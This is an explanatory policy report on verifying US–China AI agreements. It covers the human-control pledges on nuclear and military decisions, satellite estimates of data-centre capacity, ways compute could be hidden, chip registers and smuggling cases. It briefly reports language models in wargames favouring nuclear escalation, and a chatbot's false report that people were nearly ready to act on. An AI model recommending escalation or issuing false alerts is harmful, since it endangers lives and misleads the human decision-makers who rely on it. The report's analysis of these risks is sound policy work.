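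These results do not show that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war 95% of the time. The figure is a rough estimate even for these games. If the 21 games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 77% and 99%, but they were not fully independent because they involved the same three models. The models were playing characters in a contest with winners and losers, and may have drawn on strategy books and thrillers in their training data. Payne had no human players for comparison. All three models now have newer successors.

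These simulations can show that a model's behaviour changes with the wording or the time limit, and that restraint in one setting does not carry over to another. They don't measure how likely a real command system is to fail, because a real system would probably use narrower software to sort sensor data, and officers would stand between any language model and the leader. An experiment closer to the danger would give trained officers a false alarm, with and without advice from a model, and count how many passed the alarm on.

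### A promise nobody can inspect

Neither country can check whether the other keeps the Lima pledge. Nuclear command software runs on closed networks in some of each country's best-protected buildings, and an inspector who learned how it worked would also learn how to block its data or feed it false data. A government could also replace the software the day after an inspection. Even full access to the code would not show whether a leader was really deciding or just approving what appeared on the screen.

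The pledge may hold even though cheating would almost certainly go undetected. The earlier test of when cheating is worthwhile then depends only on whether a leader would gain by it, and most would lose. The US president alone can order a nuclear strike, and Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces. A machine that could launch by itself would take power from them and give some of it to the engineers who programmed it. China's white paper of November 2025 gives preventing "unauthorized actions" as a reason for human control, as one would expect from a party that worries about its army's loyalty.

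This reasoning has two weak points. First, a leader who expects to die in the first strike may want to delegate the decision, as the Soviet leadership partly did with Perimeter. Second, leaders who are determined to keep the final decision have no similar reason to keep people in charge of assessing warnings, where the incentive is to be fast. The pledge is therefore most reliable for the final decision, where governments were already least likely to use AI.

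Critics have good reason to discount the statement, because it required neither country to change anything and doesn't mention warning systems. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers still had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Countries can also make such pledges and still behave alarmingly. In January 2022 the five main nuclear powers declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on a special alert.

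Defenders reply that the statement is a first step toward a shared norm. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest it as a model for later understandings on AI. The principle has also spread. India abstained on the UN resolution but told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan has endorsed the principle too. Officials who want to stop an automation project can also cite their leader's promise.

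On balance, the critics are right about what the pledge does now. It could still lead to more, as its defenders say, but two years have passed without the follow-up that would justify their hopes.

### Making the pledge more specific

A simple improvement would be for China to adopt the allies' wording and promise human involvement in informing a nuclear decision as well as making it. The United States already claims to do this, so it would give up nothing. But China would have to say something about its warning systems, which it has so far avoided doing.

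The two governments could also explain their doctrine to each other. The UN resolution urges nuclear powers to publish how they keep people in control and to describe their methods voluntarily, as far as national security allows. Agreed definitions would help, since Russia has complained that nobody knows what human control means. In 2015 the five main nuclear powers published a glossary of nuclear terms, which a working group led by China had spent several years preparing. A second edition could define terms such as "human control", "decision support" and "automated launch".

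It would be useful for the United States and China to describe particular safeguards in their warning systems. The United States has long sought to confirm signs of an attack with two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects. Each country could state that it follows this rule and that no single program processes both sets of data before officers see them. It could add that officers can always look at the raw readings and that no language model writes or edits a warning. None of this would reveal where the sensors are or how well they work.

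The other side still couldn't verify such statements, but they would be specific enough for officials to know if they were violating them. An engineer told to merge the two data feeds could cite a rule against it, which the Lima sentence does not provide.

Advance notice of missile tests would help regardless of what software warning systems use, and it is easy to verify because the other country's satellites can detect the launch. A regular arrangement, rather than occasional notices like China's in September 2024, would leave fewer unexpected launches for any warning system to misread.

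The obstacles are mostly political. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has also long seen secrecy as a way to protect its smaller arsenal, and it presses the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States refuses to do. Meanwhile, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control on 4 December 2026 and specifically mentioned early warning systems, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

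### The Shenzhen understanding on "major military actions"

Trump and Xi appear to have extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The evidence is a CNBC interview the next day, in which Bessent listed the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

The Straits Times quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

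These promises differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, though it assumes software will make some of them. The second applies only to major actions. The third covers only the start of an operation, so once a general had approved a campaign, software could choose targets for weeks without breaking the promise.

China's published account was narrower. According to NDTV, it mentioned a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. VOA found no written statement from either side that included the agreement on military decisions. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same point. Without a joint text, outsiders can't tell whether Chinese officials are content with Bessent's description or think Xi agreed to something vaguer.

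TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved in military decisions* points out that the governments have yet to settle which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough. "Major" is hard to define because an action's size doesn't always match its danger. Sinking one patrol boat near Taiwan could start a war, while a large exercise might be harmless. Some defences also have to act without waiting for approval, such as a warship's close-range guns, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. Neither navy is likely to give up automatic firing.

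The two countries' existing policies do little to answer the second question. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves commanders and officials to decide what is appropriate. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed several features of unacceptable weapons, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. Very few weapons would meet the full description, so China could accept a ban on them and still automate a great deal.

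Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war, and that they should develop them before a disaster. In the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026, people were reportedly ready to act on a chatbot's false report, and a rule that only required human involvement would not have stopped them. A more useful agreement might require a named officer to see the evidence behind any software recommendation and to approve the targets, area and time limit before an attack.

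## Measuring data centres and their power supply from outside

Large AI data centres are much easier to observe from outside than the procedures behind a nuclear decision. Analysts can roughly estimate a data centre's computing capacity from commercial satellite images.

In November 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI compared two such sites: Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger is one of the largest in China but has about 7% as much computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

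The estimates behind that figure come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger*, and the number of Huawei chips comes from Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, measured by its theoretical top speed.

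| | Colossus 2 (June 2026) | Horinger (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Chips | About 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Computing capacity | 1,112,000 H100-equivalents | 81,000 H100-equivalents |
| Capacity per megawatt | 1,175 | 476 |
| Capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |

Horinger has 18% as much power as Colossus 2, and each megawatt at Horinger supports only about 40% as much computing because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 7%. The ratio may fall to about 6% before it rises, because Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, when Horinger should have roughly 104,000.

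### Finding a site and checking that it runs

The search usually starts with a tip, such as a company announcement, a permit or a local news story. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a case in which analysts knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large new buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

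A data centre can look much like a warehouse from above, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Chinese substations are often inside a building, but the cables leading out of it are still visible.

Horinger was easy to identify, since Huawei had announced it and builders began clearing the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony. Satellite images were more useful for working out when each building started operating. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Epoch saw these smears on Building 1's cooling towers in June 2025 and concluded that the building was running. In March 2026 Building 4 had cooling towers too, but no vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May the fans were turning and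 cars were parked outside.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its computers can use. Epoch counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

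Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so Epoch divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get IT power. Two more steps lead to computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

Computing capacity = number of chips × speed of each chip

The overhead factor accounts for the power used by the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. Epoch puts it at 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 systems, so a chip rated at 1,200 watts needs almost 2,100 watts in total. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

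Several independent sources support the estimate for Colossus 2. SpaceX reported in a securities filing that its first cluster there had about 110,000 processors and used about 210 MW. Later additions brought the servers' total to roughly 830 MW, or 946 MW of IT power including overhead. Epoch calculated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines.

There was no such filing for Horinger. Xataka reports that Epoch estimated the chips there from Huawei's sales and checked the power against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The four buildings with heavy cooling can remove 286 MW of heat, and three of the four were running.

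Epoch also assumed that 76% of the racks, the frames that hold the servers, were full. That is the reported rate for the wider Horinger New Area, and the rate in Huawei's own buildings may differ. If all of Huawei's racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 10% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The cooling calculation is also uncertain, because a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch's errors in practice have been smaller, and it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is exact and the one for Horinger is off by up to that factor, Horinger's IT power could be anywhere from about 5% to 10% of Colossus 2's, so it would still be much the smaller site.

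Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too high for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images. Two governments using the method to check an agreement would need to settle those instructions first, or they could reach different results from the same image.

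### A worked example for one gigawatt

Suppose the substation and cooling equipment suggest that a site can draw one gigawatt in total, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for around a million American homes. Epoch assumes that total power is 1.4 times IT power, or 1.2 times if the site belongs to one of the largest cloud companies. Dividing one gigawatt by 1.4 leaves 714 MW for computing.

At Colossus 2 each chip accounts for about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power, so 714 MW would support about 332,000 of the same chips. Each chip is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, which gives a total of 840,000 H100-equivalents. With Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, the same power would support about 475,000 chips but only 340,000 H100-equivalents. For Google's own chips, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, so 714 MW would support about 600,000.

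| Chips as at | All racks full | 76% full | Half full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 840,000 | 638,000 | 420,000 |
| Google Omaha | 600,000 | 456,000 | 300,000 |
| Horinger | 340,000 | 259,000 | 170,000 |

The same building could therefore hold between 170,000 and 840,000 H100-equivalents, a much wider range than the usual error in measuring its power. After counting the fans, an analyst would learn more by identifying the chips inside than by recounting.

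These figures also go out of date. Epoch found that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Those rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites has grown by around 40% a year. An owner can also replace old chips without changing the outside of the building much. Epoch expects Google's Omaha site to have 4.5 times its present computing capacity by late 2028 with only 1.7 times the power.

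Even full racks don't always run at full power. AI data centres typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI.

### Heat and electricity records

Thermal images can help show how much of a site is in use. They show which of the cooling units visible in an ordinary photograph are giving off heat, even at night. The British company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres and that a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. Frequent images would show when a hall was switched on or off, though wind and weather make it hard to estimate power use from surface temperature.

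Thermal images wouldn't necessarily show that a site was running AI. One of SatVu's images, described in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, shows a Bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, giving off a great deal of heat.

Electricity records can also fail to distinguish data centres from other large users. A data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat overnight, unlike that of most commercial buildings, but so does the demand of a paper mill, a chemical plant or an aluminium smelter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites American government figures for 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, some of them as large as 500 MW. It also points out that this kind of monitoring needs the electricity company's help. The US government could probably get American records, but China's state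 grid seems unlikely to hand over its own without an agreement.

Grid records can also miss a site that generates its own electricity. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Campaign groups suing the company in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The company may have added turbines in the meantime, or the regulator may have counted only some types, but either way the images helped check what officials had been told.

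### How large a hidden site could be

Many AI data centres go unnoticed by the public even though no one is trying to hide them. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so they presumably know of more.

A data centre's outward signs fade as it gets smaller, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites stop being reliable below about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

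| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Very unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | The whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, and a government with better images might detect data centres well below 10 MW. Detection depends on a site's power, so more efficient chips let an owner hide more computing. At the efficiency Epoch expects of Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW would support about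 23,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether a site that small matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 35 hours to carry out 10²⁴ operations, 15 days for 10²⁵ and four years for 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposals to cap training runs at all three levels. Satellites that reliably found sites above 10 MW would help greatly to enforce the highest cap but would be almost useless for the lowest.

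All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 would be larger than Horinger is now. They also suggest a rough upper limit of a million chips, the number they think would still be unaccounted for after investigators had traced as many as possible through sales records.

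*Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a US–China agreement, is more optimistic. The group estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they had access to satellite images and to customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. This figure is a share of chips, not the chance of finding a particular hidden site. If one owner held the remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, that owner would have about 300,000, well over twice as many as Horinger.

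### How long detection might take

The earlier test of when cheating is worthwhile depends on the chance of detecting it in time to respond. Construction gives some warning. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first working building. Colossus 2 took less than eight months because SpaceX started with an existing building. Its first computers were running about six weeks after a satellite photographed 121 chillers beside the building.

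Published estimates give little information about how long it would take to find a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether a method can find a site of a given size, and they describe the uncertainty about concealed sites as large. A simple calculation can illustrate the delay. If analysts checked every plausible location once a quarter and had a 20% chance each time of recognising a hidden data centre, they would have a 59% chance of finding it within a year and an 83% chance within two.

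But that assumes each picture gives an independent chance of detection, and a well-disguised site may be as hard to recognise in the fourth picture as in the first. If satellites could never expose half of the good hiding places, the chances would fall to 30% and 42%.

The 20% and the half are invented figures. In Gan's model of a joint pause, deterring the follower from cheating required about a 32% chance of catching it within the first 12 months. Satellites that gave a 30% chance would fall just short. A source inside the project or a supplier's records might raise the chance enough to deter it.

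### Underground, under water or inside a factory

An underground data centre would have no rooftop fans, but it would still have to get rid of its heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW of power. Nearly all of that becomes heat, which has to leave as hot air or warm water through vents or pipes that a thermal camera might detect. The owner would probably want to build near a river or inside a hydroelectric dam, where there is cold water and heavy power cables would not look out of place.

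The excavation may be visible, but according to the same paper, methods for detecting it may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. China and the United States both dig many tunnels. A hidden site also might not need the grid, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts.

Seawater could cool a data centre placed underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a submerged site could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs still need technicians to fix or replace equipment by hand. Thermal images would probably reveal such a site only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and small uncrewed submarines look more promising for detection, especially if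 both governments let them operate off their coasts.

An old factory may be the most practical place to hide a data centre. An aluminium smelter, for example, uses hundreds of megawatts day and night, so a data centre that took over part of its supply would barely change the electricity records. The site would already have a substation and cables, and nobody would need to clear land.

Cooling is again the weak point. A smelter has no use for dozens of chillers, and an analyst comparing pictures from before and after would see them appear. The owner could put them under a roof with openings at the side, or use river water instead, but either would cost money and reduce efficiency. The smelter would also produce less metal unless it found more electricity elsewhere.

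Analysts often can't confirm a suspicion from images alone. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest checking suppliers' documents, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides the chips. A government that bought cooling equipment for 100 MW but declared no data centre to put it in would need to explain the purchase.

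### Many small sites

The owner could also split up the chips. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each would together match a large data centre, and each would look like a hospital or a supermarket from above. If each site had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one would be 99.4%. But finding one site would expose only 1% of the capacity, and investigators might take the site for an ordinary business and not realise that it belonged to a larger operation.

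Training one model across many sites is harder than running many copies of a finished one, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Fast fibre links help. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres in 2023, but those were large sites with excellent connections.

Training over weaker links has made limited progress. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. It also cites an estimate that training a leading model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5–10% of all such devices in the world, which no government could organise secretly.

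A hundred hidden sites with proper AI chips would be much more manageable, though. Training methods that need less communication are also improving, and Koopmanschap and Barten list them among the reasons a limit based on large sites may not last. The fibre between the sites would also leave traces, as would the hundreds of people needed to run them.

### Data centres in orbit

In November 2026 US regulators licensed SpaceX to operate satellites carrying data centres. Inspectors couldn't visit such satellites, but operators couldn't hide them as they could a data centre in a basement, because governments and even amateurs track objects in orbit and every launch is visible.

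Analysts would estimate the computing capacity of orbital data centres much as they do on the ground, but from solar panels instead of cooling towers. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre. If the panels convert a quarter of it into electricity, matching Colossus 2's 946 MW would take nearly three square kilometres of them, plus large radiators, since a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, that would take more than 9,000 satellites, each with about 300 square metres of panels.

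An observer could therefore estimate the maximum computing capacity of each satellite. Finding out what it was computing would be harder than on Earth, because inspectors can't visit and the owner could plausibly say that it was processing photographs or relaying internet traffic. NSDPI (2026), from a security policy institute at the University of Virginia, describes computing in orbit as a geopolitical contest and notes that China is building ground stations and partnerships across Africa and South America. If the two governments ever limit the size of training runs, they will need to say whether the limit covers computers in orbit, preferably while there are still few of them.

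### What the pictures leave out

Outsiders have to rely on what people tell them to learn whether a site is training models or serving them to customers. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said the chips were for answering users' requests and that there was no current intention to train on them. Even if that is true now, the company could later start training on the chips without changing the cooling fans that outsiders can see.

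An outside observer also cannot tell which model is running in a data centre or who is using it. Outsiders know from announcements and filings that Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner. The users of many other sites are secret, and Epoch lists Google DeepMind only as a possible user of the Omaha site. Overhead images would not reveal a Chinese company renting chips in a third country either.

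Better software lets a data centre do more with the same power. If an improvement halved the computing needed to train a given model, a 100 MW site could do what used to take 200 MW, and it would look the same from outside. A ceiling on power that seemed strict when the two governments signed an agreement could be generous a few years later.

### More visible in America

American data centres are much easier to study than Chinese ones. They usually need air quality permits for their backup generators, and local governments often put the applications online, sometimes with blueprints and the owner's name. Companies raising money have to describe their assets to investors. When neighbours sue, as they did over the turbines in Southaven, the court papers contain more details. Epoch had six separate sources for the power of each building at one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas.

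At Horinger the analysts relied mainly on images. They also found some Chinese documents, including a local government announcement in September 2026 that Building 2 had completed a step towards opening. But permits are harder to find, which matters most for plans, because satellites can't photograph them. Epoch can tell that Horinger's Building 6 is under construction, but it can only guess whether the campus will eventually grow to 50 buildings, as one report suggests.

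So if an agreement relied only on what each side could see from outside, Beijing would initially see more than Washington. The two governments could narrow the gap by exchanging lists of their AI data centres above a certain size, perhaps 50 MW, with the location, owner and maximum power of each. China would be revealing more than the United States, and may refuse for that reason. If it agreed, American satellites could check every entry, and China would find it hard to explain the omission of such a large site as an oversight.

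## Counting AI chips and checking what they run

The two governments would learn little about each other's computing capacity from lists of large data centres unless inspectors also counted the chips inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the chips, while many small sites may soon be able to train a model together.

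### From the factory to the rack

A lithography machine uses light to print an AI chip's pattern on a silicon wafer, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory cuts the wafer into processors, and a packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Other companies then build and sell servers containing the packaged chips.

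| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could observe |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Every machine, its buyer and its location |
| Advanced factories | TSMC | Wafers started and working processors produced |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks made and sold to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, with their identifiers |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE | Which chips went into which server |
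| Shipment | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow and many small resellers | Customs and delivery papers |
| Installation | Data centre owners | Chips on the racks, and their replies over a network |

The first four stages involve so few companies that inspectors could watch them all. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could even halt production if tracking failed. They also think a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

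Each stage also limits the next. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and a country has 800,000 stacks, the country can finish at most 100,000 chips, no matter how many processors its factories make. Software has no such limit because it can be copied without using up anything scarce.

Chips are harder to track once they are in servers. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server makers and some from resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors but describes the resellers as numerous small firms around the world. Under American rules, Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless Nvidia knows the reseller means to divert them.

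### How many chips each country makes

Even American output has to be estimated, because the companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025) explains that Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported revenue among its chip models, then uses estimated prices to calculate the number of chips. Epoch AI can compare the result with Nvidia's own figures for its two recent generations, which are four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips up to October 2025.

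Google's chips add substantially to the American total. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

China's own production is much smaller. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates US output in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip) and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1–2% as much computing capacity. Factories in Taiwan make most of the American companies' chips.

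The highest estimate for Huawei is more than two and a half times the lowest. Huawei is privately owned and doesn't report its chip sales, so analysts can't estimate the number from revenue as they do for Nvidia. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines and doesn't publish the share of its AI processors that work. A factory where 60% work produces twice as many usable ones as a factory where 30% do. Stockpiles also make the count harder, because a chip finished this year may contain both processors made by TSMC, which Huawei obtained through an intermediary, and foreign memory that Chinese companies bought up before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024.

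The two Huawei figures differ by 98,000 B300-equivalents, or very roughly 245,000 H100-equivalents, which is about three times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. China could leave that much capacity out of a declaration, and its declared total could still fall within the range of outside estimates for a single year.

### A register and a random check

An accounting system would begin with each government declaring every AI chip on its territory above an agreed performance level, with its serial number, owner and location. Factories would then add each new chip to the register, owners would report every sale, move and disposal, and inspectors would check the register against the chips installed in data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip.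 This would give companies a reason to choose their customers carefully.

Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, and 1,000 of them (1%) are not where the register says. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being in place, so the probability that a check of 300 finds at least one gap is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total. With a million declared chips, 300 checks would still give a 95% chance of detecting that 1%, or 10,000 chips, were missing. Detecting 1,000 missing chips with the same probability would take about 3,000 checks among a million chips, and about 60,000 among the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide count.

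Inspectors must also sample chips at random from all the data centres. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 20 data centres and all 1,000 missing chips come from one of them. Inspectors who checked 100 chips at each of three randomly chosen sites would have only a 15% chance of visiting the right one. Inspectors would also need to arrive at short notice, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends, or the owner could bring in chips from elsewhere.

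A cheaper method is to make owners send their chips to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Commerce Department pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The checks would start in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in a study they cite of 1,056 Nvidia chips.

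Those replacements could cause false alarms. In a stock of 100,000 chips, owners would replace about 450 a year. If they took a month to update the register, around 38 entries would be wrong at any time, and a check of 300 chips would include at least one wrong entry about 11% of the time. The two governments would need to agree how quickly owners must report a replacement and what proof they must keep, such as the broken chip.

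Random checks can't find chips that nobody declared, because inspectors choose their sample from the register. They could examine all 100,000 declared chips, find every one in place and still know nothing about 20,000 more in a tunnel. The only protection is to compare the register with production and sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

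A register that reliably caught new AI chips could start with poor records of existing ones and still cover most computing power fairly soon, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued and owners scrapped nothing, chips made after an agreement began would supply 60% of all capacity after one year and 84% after two. But inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC, and a secret stock of older chips could still be large enough for a forbidden training run.

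### Smuggling as a test of the records

Exporters already have to keep many of the records that a register would use, including licences, invoices and shipping papers, but smugglers have got around them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total computing capacity.

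Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated the size of the Chinese black market from the number of sellers and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but the first relies on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier paper, announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

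Trade statistics contain a clue that didn't come from an informer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is large enough to investigate.

Physical inspections have failed too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, described by Avellar and Grunewald, the group set up non-working copies of the servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Checking stickers would not have exposed the copies. Inspectors would have had to switch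 the machines on and verify the chips' identities using the cryptographic keys built into them.

In another case, smugglers replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and described the chips on the paperwork as generic computer parts, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. Prosecutors seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

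The Megaspeed case is a test of both chip records and the willingness to act on them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered the equivalent of about 86,000. If the other 50,000 were missing from a register, ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of finding a gap. But some may have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none went to China.

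The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police that June, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. But a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission.

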